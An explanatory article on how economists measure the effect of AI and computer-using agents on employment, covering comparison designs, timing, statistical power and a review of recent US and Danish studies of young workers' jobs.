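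Differences between exposed and unexposed workers make this comparison less reliable. In Anthropic's data, the most exposed workers earned 47% more than unexposed workers, and 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of unexposed workers. Economic Innovation Group (2025) found that 70% of the least exposed workers were men, while the most exposed fifth was nearly evenly split between men and women. A slump in construction would therefore raise unemployment mainly among the less exposed workers used for comparison, which could hide an effect of AI.

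The estimated effect also depends on whether changes in unemployment are measured in percentage points or in percent. Suppose a recession raises every group's unemployment rate by a fifth, from 3.0% to 3.6% in exposed jobs and from 4.0% to 4.8% in others. A regression in percentage points would then estimate that AI reduced unemployment by 0.2 points, even though both rates rose by the same 20%. When groups start at different rates, an ordinary recession can't produce parallel trends in both units.

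The estimated effect of AI also depends on which earlier downturn is used for comparison. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more in jobs less exposed to AI, because more of them had to be done in person. But Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in early 2020 fell more in exposed occupations. Using 2020 could therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether the outcome measured is unemployment or job postings.

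Some studies build a better comparison group. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) combines less exposed occupations into a synthetic group, weighting them so that the group's earlier path resembles that of the exposed occupations. This accounts for differences that were already visible, but a new shock can still hit one group harder.

All these comparisons measure only relative effects. If office workers who lose their jobs to agents start competing for work in shops, unemployment rises in the comparison group as well, and δ comes out too small.

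### Were the groups already moving apart?

Labour economists check parallel trends with an event study, which estimates a separate δ for each month or quarter before and after the chosen date, using one period just before it as the baseline. If the assumption is reasonable, the estimates before the date should stay close to zero.

Suppose the unemployment gap between exposed and other jobs had been widening by 0.1 points a quarter for a year before an agent's release. If it continued at that pace, it would be 0.5 points wider five quarters after the release, and anyone relying on a before-and-after comparison would attribute most or all of that increase to the agent. An event study would show that the gap started widening before the release.

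Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, and Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April of that year. ChatGPT can't have caused these changes, because they began more than six months before it was released.

Passing the test isn't proof, however. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) compares wages in more and less exposed neighbourhoods. Its main event study passes (p = 0.916), but a variant fails (p = 0.004), and the paper advises caution about the estimate that depends on the variant. Beijing also had a crackdown on technology firms, a pandemic and a property slump in the same years. Wages in the two groups of neighbourhoods could have moved together until 2022 and then diverged because of the property slump,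 which a test of earlier years can't detect. The test can also miss a real difference if the data are noisy or cover few earlier periods.

### Comparisons within the same firm and month

Payroll records allow a stricter comparison, between exposed and less exposed workers at the same firm in the same month. To make it, the regression includes a constant for each firm in each month, instead of one for each month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), an earlier version of a study of US payrolls by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, explains that this absorbs shocks that hit all of a firm's workers regardless of their exposure to AI.

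Suppose higher interest rates lead a software company to cut every team by 10%. Researchers using an ordinary comparison might attribute the cuts to AI, because most of the company's workers are in jobs exposed to it. With the within-firm comparison, they would find no difference between the company's teams and so attribute none of the cuts to AI.

But suppose the company responds to higher interest rates by cancelling new products, and cuts developers by 15% and receptionists by 5%. Comparing the two jobs would still show a 10-point gap, even though interest rates caused it. The Section 174 change creates the same problem, because it made developers more expensive but not receptionists.

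The method can also remove real effects of AI. If a rival that uses agents takes the company's customers and everyone at the company loses their job, the within-firm comparison again shows no difference.

In their February note on the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that, with these controls, the decline among young workers in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They said other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. This is a substantial concession, but the later date also makes AI a more plausible cause, because firms had had longer to start using it.

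### Comparing young workers with older ones

Studies of young workers often add a comparison by age. Meng and Chen use:

R = [ln(young, exposed) − ln(young, other)] − [ln(older, exposed) − ln(older, other)]

Each term is the logarithm of the number of people employed. If R falls, employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen relative to that of older workers. A shock that reduces employment in an occupation by the same percentage at every age leaves R unchanged, provided the mix of occupations is similar at each age.

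A hiring freeze can lower R even if employers don't prefer older workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine a profession with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, it hires and dismisses nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group aged 22–25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay about level because younger colleagues age into them. If high interest rates caused a deeper freeze in exposed jobs, the result would look very much like AI replacing beginners.

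Meng and Chen also compared recent years with earlier downturns, as in the last step of the invented example. R fell by 0.178 between 2021–22 and the end of 2025, by 0.168 around the 2001 recession and by 0.193 around the 2008–09 recession. Each fall is a relative loss of about 15–18%. Subtracting either earlier fall from the recent one would leave little or no decline to attribute to AI.

That subtraction probably removes too much. Employment of older workers in less exposed industries fell in both earlier episodes but rose in the recent one, so the recent one wasn't a downturn of similar size. Young workers lost as much ground as in a recession, but without the general loss of jobs. Possible explanations include AI, a hiring freeze and the end of the technology boom.

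Two further checks by Meng and Chen show that something unusual happened, but it may have happened to whole sectors and not specifically to the industries most exposed to AI. First, they calculated the same change for 30 overlapping periods outside the 2007–09 recession. The recent fall was well outside the usual range of −0.084 to 0.083. Second, they shuffled the "exposed" label among industries 999 times. A gap as large as the real one was very rare when any industry could get the label (p = 0.002), but it appeared about one time in eight when they shuffled only within broad sectors (p = 0.121).

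### Hiring, dismissals and job searches

An unemployment rate can't show whether people are losing jobs faster or taking longer to find them. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at s/(s + f). With s at 1% and f at 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. It rises to 4.8% if f falls to 20%, or if instead s rises to 1.25%.

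Data on flows into and out of unemployment can show whether a rise in unemployment comes from dismissals or slower hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that the recent rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI came from people taking longer to find jobs. This is evidence against mass dismissals, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause, because high interest rates also discourage hiring.

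The explanation for a fall in employment also depends on how hires and separations are counted. Employment changes by hires minus separations, plus adjustments such as people moving into another age group. Meng and Chen used two counting methods to break down the recent relative decline in employment among young workers. Separations explain most of the decline if everyone who started or left a job during a quarter is counted, but hires explain most of it if people who did both within the quarter are excluded. The net change is the same either way, so "employers stopped hiring" and "young people left faster" can both describe the same data.

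New graduates are easy to miss. Surveys usually assign unemployed people to their last occupation, and someone who has never had a job has none. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the group's unemployment rate.

### The mix of occupations

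A broader method asks whether people's occupations are changing unusually fast. The dissimilarity index is:

D = ½ × Σ |s(i,t) − s(i,0)|

Here s(i,t) is occupation i's share of all workers at time t, s(i,0) is its share at the start, and Σ sums the differences over all occupations. Suppose three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of workers to 45%, 32% and 23%. The differences add up to 10 points, and D is half that, or 5%, which means one worker in twenty would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

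D is useful here because it doesn't change when a recession shrinks every occupation by the same percentage. But most recessions hit construction harder than teaching, which raises D. D also doesn't change when employers replace junior staff with senior staff in the same occupation. And if an occupation with 0.5% of all workers lost half of them to agents, D would rise by only about 0.25 points. Survey error also raises D, because random differences in either direction count as change.

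Brookings describes a study by the Budget Lab at Yale that looks for changes in the mix of occupations. The researchers say their method might miss a small disruption but would clearly detect a large one. They also compared the speed of change with that in the early years of computers and the internet, which is a sensible benchmark because occupations are always changing.

The table summarises what each design can and can't remove.

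| Design | Deals with | Can still mistake for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs against other jobs | Shocks that hit both groups equally | Interest rates, the end of the technology boom, the tax change |
| Subtracting an earlier downturn | The usual extra sensitivity of exposed jobs | Anything new in this downturn, such as the tax change |
| Event study | Nothing by itself, but reveals trends that began too early | A shock that arrived at the same time as AI |
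| Same firm and month | Shocks common to a firm, including much of the effect of interest rates | Cuts aimed at particular jobs, such as developers |
| Young against older workers | Shocks that hit all ages in an occupation equally | A general hiring freeze |
| Job flows | Confusion between dismissals and slow hiring | Any other cause of slow hiring |
| Occupational mix | Shocks that hit all occupations in proportion | Recessions that hit some occupations harder |

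### When did agents arrive?

All the before-and-after designs need a date, and computer-using agents don't have an obvious one. The candidates range from Anthropic's first public beta in October 2024 to GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. As Frank and colleagues argue, models improve continuously, so no single release separates the periods before and after AI.

| Starting point | Advantage | Problem |
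|---|---|---|
| Release | Public, and the same for every firm | Most firms aren't using the agent yet |
| Adoption | Closer to when work changes | Firms that adopt early differ from the rest |
| Heavy use | Closest to when an agent could replace staff | Rarely recorded, and may follow a decision to cut staff |

Measuring the effect of agents from their release date can understate it. Suppose agents raise unemployment in exposed jobs by 0.6 percentage points, but only from 18 months after release, when firms have finished testing them. The average increase over the first 24 months would be only 0.15 points. Firms may use a new technology very little at first. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff review completed mostly in June, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

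The same lag can help to rule out AI as a cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that almost half of the early fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch its business version of ChatGPT until that August, so few large companies can have reorganised their staff around it by June.

Employers could also leave jobs unfilled before they adopt agents, because they expect agents to do the work soon. In an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do came to expect more automation but didn't change their hiring plans. That makes early reactions less likely, though what employers say in a survey may differ from what they do a year later.

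Measuring changes in jobs from the date a firm adopts an agent creates a different problem. The Irish Times mentions a study in which the companies that used AI most intensively hired 10% more workers than before. AI may not have caused that hiring, since growing companies may be quicker to buy new tools. It is fairer to compare adopters with similar firms that adopt the same agent a year later, because those firms are also the kind that buy it.

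Seasonal changes in unemployment can also distort a comparison. Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year. A study that compared the summer before Astra's release with the autumn after it would probably find that unemployment fell, even if some graduates had lost their jobs to agents. Fairlie and Wu avoided this by comparing summer 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared 2026 with the previous four years rather than choosing a date when AI arrived.

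Guessing the date is risky because a researcher can keep trying dates until one seems to show an effect. Three possible dates, three exposure scores and three outcomes make 27 tests. If AI had no effect and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 75% (1 − 0.95²⁷). Tests on the same workers overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but it's still far above 5%. Someone who reports only the most striking of the 27 results may mistake luck for an effect of AI.

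### How large does an effect have to be?

Suppose a survey samples 1,000 people from exposed occupations before an agent's release and another 1,000 afterwards, and about 6% of each group are unemployed. The standard error of each unemployment rate is √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000), or 0.75 percentage points. The standard error of the change between them is √2 times as large, about 1.06 points. The measured change must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 2.1 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

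A real rise from 6% to 8% would therefore go undetected more than half the time. The minimum detectable effect is usually defined as the true change that a study would find 80% of the time. That change must be 2.8 times the typical error, rather than 1.96 times, which is about 3 percentage points here. A rise from 6% to 9% would increase the number of unemployed people by half, and anyone working in the field would notice that without a survey.

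Difference-in-differences needs even more data, because it adds up the errors in four rates. A survey would need about 48,000 people in each group in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.5 points in the invented example. Detecting the remaining 0.2 points would take about 300,000, even if the 0.3 points from the earlier downturn were known exactly.

Studies can detect smaller effects by combining data from many months. Anthropic estimates that its comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point, which is still an increase of a third for a group with 3% unemployment. Meng and Chen estimate that the smallest effect they could detect from November 2022 to June 2025 was 0.113, or a relative fall of about 11% in young people's employment. A finding of "no significant effect" over that period is therefore compatible with young people losing one job in twenty.

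Treating each worker as a separate observation can also make a study look more precise than it is. If a bank eliminates a type of job, one decision affects thousands of workers, so they don't provide thousands of separate pieces of evidence. The standard error of Meng and Chen's later survey estimate was 0.040 when they treated households as independent, but 0.056 when they allowed for shocks that hit whole occupations.

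The effect of agents on jobs is harder to detect because heavy use is still uncommon. If agents raised unemployment by five percentage points among the tenth of exposed workers whose employers used them heavily, the rate for all exposed workers would rise by only half a point. Researchers can detect changes that small using payroll records covering millions of people. But more data reduces only random error, so a study that attributes the effect of interest rates to agents will be wrong even if it covers ten million workers.

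### What could be fixed before the next jump

Anthropic argues for settling the method before large effects appear, because researchers who choose one afterwards can be influenced by the results. For computer-using agents, a plan could fix these things in advance:

1. **Exposure.** Eloundou and colleagues' score reflects language models as they were in early 2023. A new one could rate how much of each job consists of operating ordinary software, using several human raters and more than one AI model. Researchers should publish it with a date and keep that version for the main test.
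2. **The starting date.** The plan could use a rule instead of a date, such as the first quarter in which 10% of firms in a named survey say agents complete work for them every week.
3. **The outcomes.** Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend following wages as well as employment, and job postings as well as the number of people in work. The plan should say which outcome counts as the main one.
4. **The comparisons.** These could include a group that should react to interest rates but not to agents, such as construction workers. If their employment falls as much as that of office clerks, agents are an unlikely explanation.
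5. **The smallest effect worth finding.** If the data can detect only a three-point rise in unemployment, the plan should say so before anyone reports that agents had no effect.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks employment by age and AI exposure in payroll data, so measurement will be under way before the next agent comes out. AI use is harder to track. Anthropic has published data on how businesses use Claude, but Brookings wants all the major AI companies to do the same, because one company's customers give only a partial view.

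Meng and Chen show why it matters whether a comparison was planned in advance. Before their main analysis, they recorded and time-stamped the two periods they would compare, November 2022 to June 2025 and July 2025 to September 2026. They mark nearly everything they added later as exploratory, including the comparisons with earlier recessions and the tests with shuffled labels. The planned comparisons found little change in the first period and a relative fall of about 12% in the second. That fall shrinks to about 2% when every occupation in every state counts equally, so a plan also needs to specify how workers are weighted.

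## What have studies of AI and employment found so far?

Young Americans have found it increasingly hard to get office jobs that AI can partly do, but none of the main studies finds a general loss of jobs to AI. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to young workers' difficulty. Nearly all the evidence concerns chatbots and coding tools, so it is a poor guide to how computer-using agents will affect employment.

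### The US payroll study

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University, first released in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The researchers follow a fixed set of these firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

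The August 2026 version covers November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 at the start. They had 89, which is 19% fewer. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

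By the simple calculation above, the gap has widened by four points in 11 months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a regression that adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so comparing them with the 19% would overstate the growth.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, rather than letting more of them go. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in every kind of occupation, and the drop was at least as large where exposure was highest. Base pay hardly diverged, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

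The researchers also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, in which Claude labels requests as automating a task or helping a person with it. In occupations with one standard deviation more automating use, employment of workers aged 22–25 grew about 10 points less. This link weakened steadily with age. Helping use had no clear link with employment among young workers and a small positive link among workers over 40. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would produce this pattern, so it is the study's best evidence that AI itself played a part. It isn't conclusive, because the occupations whose tasks people automate with Claude may have other things in common.

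### Critics and replies

The most common objection concerns timing. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) points out that the job market for young workers began to deteriorate before ChatGPT was widely available, as the US central bank was raising interest rates. Frank and colleagues, and Iscenko and Curto Millet, also found that the decline began this early.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested several such explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for other features of each occupation. The table gives their results for workers aged 22–25, with ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

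| Adjusted for | Employment change relative to the least exposed fifth, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the researchers accept that their measure of sensitivity to rates may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work, because it comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes the gap little, which is evidence against either the technology slump or the Section 174 tax change being the main cause.

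The evidence is more evenly balanced on whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link was much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors followed that method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, so neither result refutes the other.

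Education is the hardest objection to answer. Adjusting for degrees halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the data are consistent both with no effect and with the entire gap. The lower figure is better if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, as it may have. But AI may also be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Few occupations can be used to separate these explanations, because none in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. However, among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed still shrank while the least exposed grew, which favours AI as the explanation.

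Young graduates' chances of finding work also began to decline long before ChatGPT, in about 2000, according to *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (Cline and Kaymak, 2025). Graduates' difficulties are therefore weaker evidence of AI's effect on employment, though the earlier decline can't by itself explain why jobs more and less exposed to AI diverged after 2022.

The pandemic also complicates the choice of starting point. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level, which a return to normal alone wouldn't do.

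### Does the payroll gap hold for the whole country?

Large firms and jobs exposed to AI make up a larger share of the ADP data than of the US economy. In that data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024. When the researchers checked the American Community Survey, a large government survey, they found a relative fall of only 2.2 points, with a range from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.1.

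In professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in the two sources, at 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs did slightly worse in ADP's data but much better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of this difference, since the national gap rises to 4.7 points without the weights. The evidence for a gap is therefore good for office industries but poor for the economy as a whole. Some young people may also have found similar work at small or new firms that ADP's sample misses.

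In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that some of their estimates became more sensitive to how they set up the analysis after they improved their data processing. These estimates, which allow for each firm's overall hiring and supplied the headline figures in 2025, still pointed towards a decline. The team now presents its results as descriptions rather than measurements of AI's effect. ADP gives the team's laboratory money and may review the paper to protect confidential information.

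### Denmark

Another way to test AI's effect is to find out which workers use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out.

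By December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to average earnings or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. The result also held for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains. The first version of the study behind these estimates, from 2025, reached the same conclusion but ruled out effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025). A later version, still titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, gives the 2% figure and extends the result to early adopters and early-career jobs.

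Work changed in ways that pay and hours don't show. Most chatbot users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

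Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, even those that also paid for tools and training. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the fall should have been larger at those workplaces. This is the most direct evidence against blaming AI for the US gap.

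However, some workers at the comparison workplaces also used AI. About 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where their employer did nothing to promote them. Suppose 80% of staff use chatbots at one group of workplaces and 40% at another, and that using one reduces a worker's hours by 5%. Average hours would then differ by only about 2%. The comparison would also miss losses at firms that don't use AI but lose customers to firms that do.

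The Danish evidence is still relevant, even though it ends in December 2024 and chatbots have improved a lot since then. About two-thirds of the gap in the US payroll data had already opened in 2024. If AI caused most of that early part, there should have been some sign of a similar gap at Danish employers who promoted chatbots, unless Danish firms respond differently.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

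Fairlie and Wu looked for an effect of AI on employment among recent graduates, the group most likely to show one first. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to follow people aged 22–25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They argue that 2026 may be the first year firms used AI widely enough for its effects on new graduates to show.

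Unemployment in this group rose in June and began to fall in July and August, as it usually does. It was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted work but weren't looking for it did not change that conclusion. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

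Using the average of the previous four summers as the baseline makes a gradual effect hard to see. Suppose AI had added half a percentage point to graduate unemployment in summer 2023 and another half-point each summer after that. By 2026 the total effect would be two points, but unemployment would be only 1.25 points above the baseline, because three of the four earlier summers already included some of the effect. The survey also has few people in such a narrow group. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found the same survey very noisy for small groups defined by age and occupation.

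*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper from the same month, reaches a much gloomier result. It compares graduates by the subject they studied. Among those with the degrees most exposed to AI, employment just after graduation fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

The two findings can both be right. A computing graduate doesn't count as unemployed if she takes a shop job that pays less than programming, gives up looking for work or returns to university. Averages also hide losses. If the most exposed subjects accounted for a fifth of graduates, a five-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates in general, but weaker evidence that AI hasn't harmed those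 who studied computing.

The Census result may partly reflect technology firms cutting back after their pandemic hiring. Graduates with degrees exposed to AI probably relied more than others on those firms for jobs, so comparing graduates across subjects doesn't remove the effect of the cutbacks.

### Why people are taking longer to find work

Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, traced higher unemployment in exposed occupations to slower job finding, and also found that the rise in unemployment since late 2022 was especially marked among young workers. The payroll study, which used a different kind of data, found a change in the same direction.

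The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond has estimated how much of the national slowdown this could explain. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) note in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* that unemployment has risen recently almost entirely because people are leaving unemployment more slowly. In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they divide the population into three groups by work history. About 55% are almost always employed, 14% rarely leave the labour force but are unemployed more often, and 31% are often outside the labour force.

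In the past, the chances of leaving unemployment rose and fell together for people with steady and less steady careers. Since 2023 they have fallen faster for people with steady careers, particularly in occupations more exposed to AI. Yet these workers account for at most a third of the national decline in the chances of leaving unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026, because few unemployed people belong to this group. People in less exposed occupations account for about half, so whatever effect AI has had, something broader is also slowing job searches.

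Borovičková and Macaluso also attribute the extra decline among steady workers in exposed jobs to AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their exposure score dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and any shock that hit office workers hardest would produce the same result. They link the only earlier gap of this kind, which opened briefly in the early 2000s, to the spread of personal computers, but those years also brought a recession and the collapse of many internet companies.

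Other research supports a general slowdown. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the share of unemployed people who have been out of work for six months or more is higher than before the pandemic for most combinations of age and education. People with four years of college are still less likely than others to be out of work that long, but their advantage is shrinking. That would fit a slowdown that affects nearly everyone, with an extra problem for graduates.

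Rodgers and Kassens of the St. Louis Fed describe the same conditions as a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms keep their staff but hire few new people, which hurts those who don't yet have a job. According to CIO Dive, they attribute roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18–24 to growing demand for AI-related skills. If they are right, AI can make it harder for beginners to find work by raising the skills employers require, even when it doesn't do the work beginners would have done.

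The Dallas Fed also found a link between exposure and falling employment only for young workers, but it disagrees with Kaymak about how employment fell. In its data, the fall came mainly from fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, and less from low job-finding rates among the unemployed. The difference may come partly from how each analysis treats people without a previous occupation. For example, a student who gets a job without first being unemployed is counted only among people who moved into work from outside the workforce.

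The bank has since become more definite about the cause. Smith (2026) concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs where it can do tasks more efficiently than people.

### Layoffs in California

California is a partial exception to the pattern of slow hiring without more layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows unemployment insurance claims in the state. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* describes this team's research as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. *New report claims older, more educated tech workers could be most at risk* (Hale, 2026) similarly reports that job losses in California have fallen disproportionately on senior, well-educated technology workers.

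This may be compatible with the studies in which only the young lose out. Claims data don't show young workers' problems well, because people generally need past earnings to claim unemployment insurance, so graduates who have never been hired don't appear in the data. California also has an unusually large technology industry, so senior programmers there could be losing jobs while experienced workers elsewhere are doing fine.

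### Studies of the whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale's October 2025 analysis of the whole US workforce covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found stability overall, according to Brookings. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* reproduces the main findings. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before employers used AI widely. Neither exposure to AI nor either type of Claude use showed any connection with changes in employment or unemployment. A June 2026 update reached much the same conclusion, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

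The strongest objection is that a stable workforce can contain a badly affected minority. Martha Gimbel, one of the Yale researchers, seems to accept this. In Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025), she describes AI's effects as "very specific impacts in very targeted populations" and thinks a slower economy matters more to young job seekers in general.

The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found that between 2022 and early 2025 the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. This is good evidence that AI wasn't the main cause of rising unemployment. It doesn't show that AI had no effect, because the least exposed workers have very different jobs and may have been hurt by a separate slump.

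Anthropic's March 2026 study, *Labor market impacts of AI* by Massenkoff and McCrory, uses the measure of observed exposure described in the previous section. It found tentative evidence that hiring of people aged 22–25 had slowed in exposed occupations (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026). Anthropic sells the product whose use it measures. It may want businesses to believe that Claude can do a lot of work, but it may also want governments to believe that Claude isn't destroying jobs. The finding is far milder than the 2025 warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Independent researchers reach similar results with other measures, which is a better reason to take the finding seriously.

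Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the evidence, mostly in June 2026, and judged the effects so far to be "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later. Their review is a fair summary of the studies available at the time, but it came before Fairlie and Wu's reassuring result and the worrying one from the Census Bureau.

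### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines do, because most of them measure different things.

| Study | People | Outcome | How it measures AI | Latest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine* | Employees of ADP's customers, by age | Number employed | Exposure scores and Claude use | June 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes in 11 exposed occupations | Earnings, hours and hiring | Chatbot use and employers' support for it | December 2024 |
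| Fairlie and Wu | US graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment | Mainly the date, with exposure in one test | August 2026 |
| Borovičková and Macaluso | All unemployed people in the US | Leaving unemployment | An exposure score from 2020 | March 2026 |
| Yale Budget Lab | All US workers | Mix of occupations and unemployment | Exposure scores and Claude use | August 2025, in the first edition |

Age explains much of the contrast between the payroll study and the national ones. People aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. The number of young workers in those groups fell by 11%, which took less than 0.7% off total employment at these firms, and that total still grew by 6%. Fort Worth Inc. reports a Dallas Fed estimate that, nationally, the decline would have added only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment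 rate since late 2022, even if all of it had turned into unemployment.

Whether a study measures employment or unemployment matters almost as much. In the payroll data, the loss of exposed jobs reduced total employment among people aged 22–25 by about six percentage points, but growth in less exposed jobs added back about four, leaving a net fall of just under 2%. If many young people took different jobs, Fairlie and Wu would see little change in unemployment even though fewer young people were starting office careers.

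Such moves also inflate the 19% gap, because each person who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. In the extreme case, where these moves produced all the growth in less exposed jobs, the true shortfall would be about 11%.

The hardest findings to reconcile are those on exposure to AI and those on its actual use. US employment has fallen in occupations where AI could do more of the work, but in Denmark it hasn't fallen more where employers promoted chatbots. Something else may have hit exposed occupations in both countries. Or AI may affect firms whether or not they promote it, through staff who use it on their own and through competition. A study of US firms with good records of when each began using AI could help to distinguish these explanations. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors can't do this with ADP's data, because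 the firms are anonymous. They found that exposed young workers fared worst in states that use Claude heavily, but those states may also have more technology firms.

Together, the results fit a general hiring slowdown that has hurt most job seekers, with an additional loss for young people in office jobs exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause of that additional loss, but the estimates are consistent with it explaining most of the loss or very little.

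### What any of this shows about agents

These studies barely measure computer-using agents, if at all. The main exposure scores are older than these agents, and the Danish survey covered chatbots. The Claude data behind the payroll study's main results come from the consumer chat product in early 2025. Later releases of the data add requests that businesses send through Anthropic's API. Some of these may come from agents, but the study doesn't separate agents that work through the screen from other uses.

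Timing is an even bigger limit. ADP's data end three months after Claude Cowork became able to control the mouse and keyboard, and Fairlie and Wu's end just before GPT-6 Astra's launch. Kaymak's commentary makes a comparison that begins in late 2022. It came out on 9 November, so it can include at most two months of data from after that launch. None of these studies gives a separate estimate for the months since September.

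The few newer figures don't show how agents are affecting employment. US employers added 29,000 jobs in September and unemployment was 4.2%, EconoTimes reports, but one month of national figures can't isolate the effect of agents. The September edition of Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in job postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 29%, down from 40% in July. A rapid loss of office jobs would widen that gap instead. However, Revelio sells workforce data, and postings can swing for many reasons in two months.

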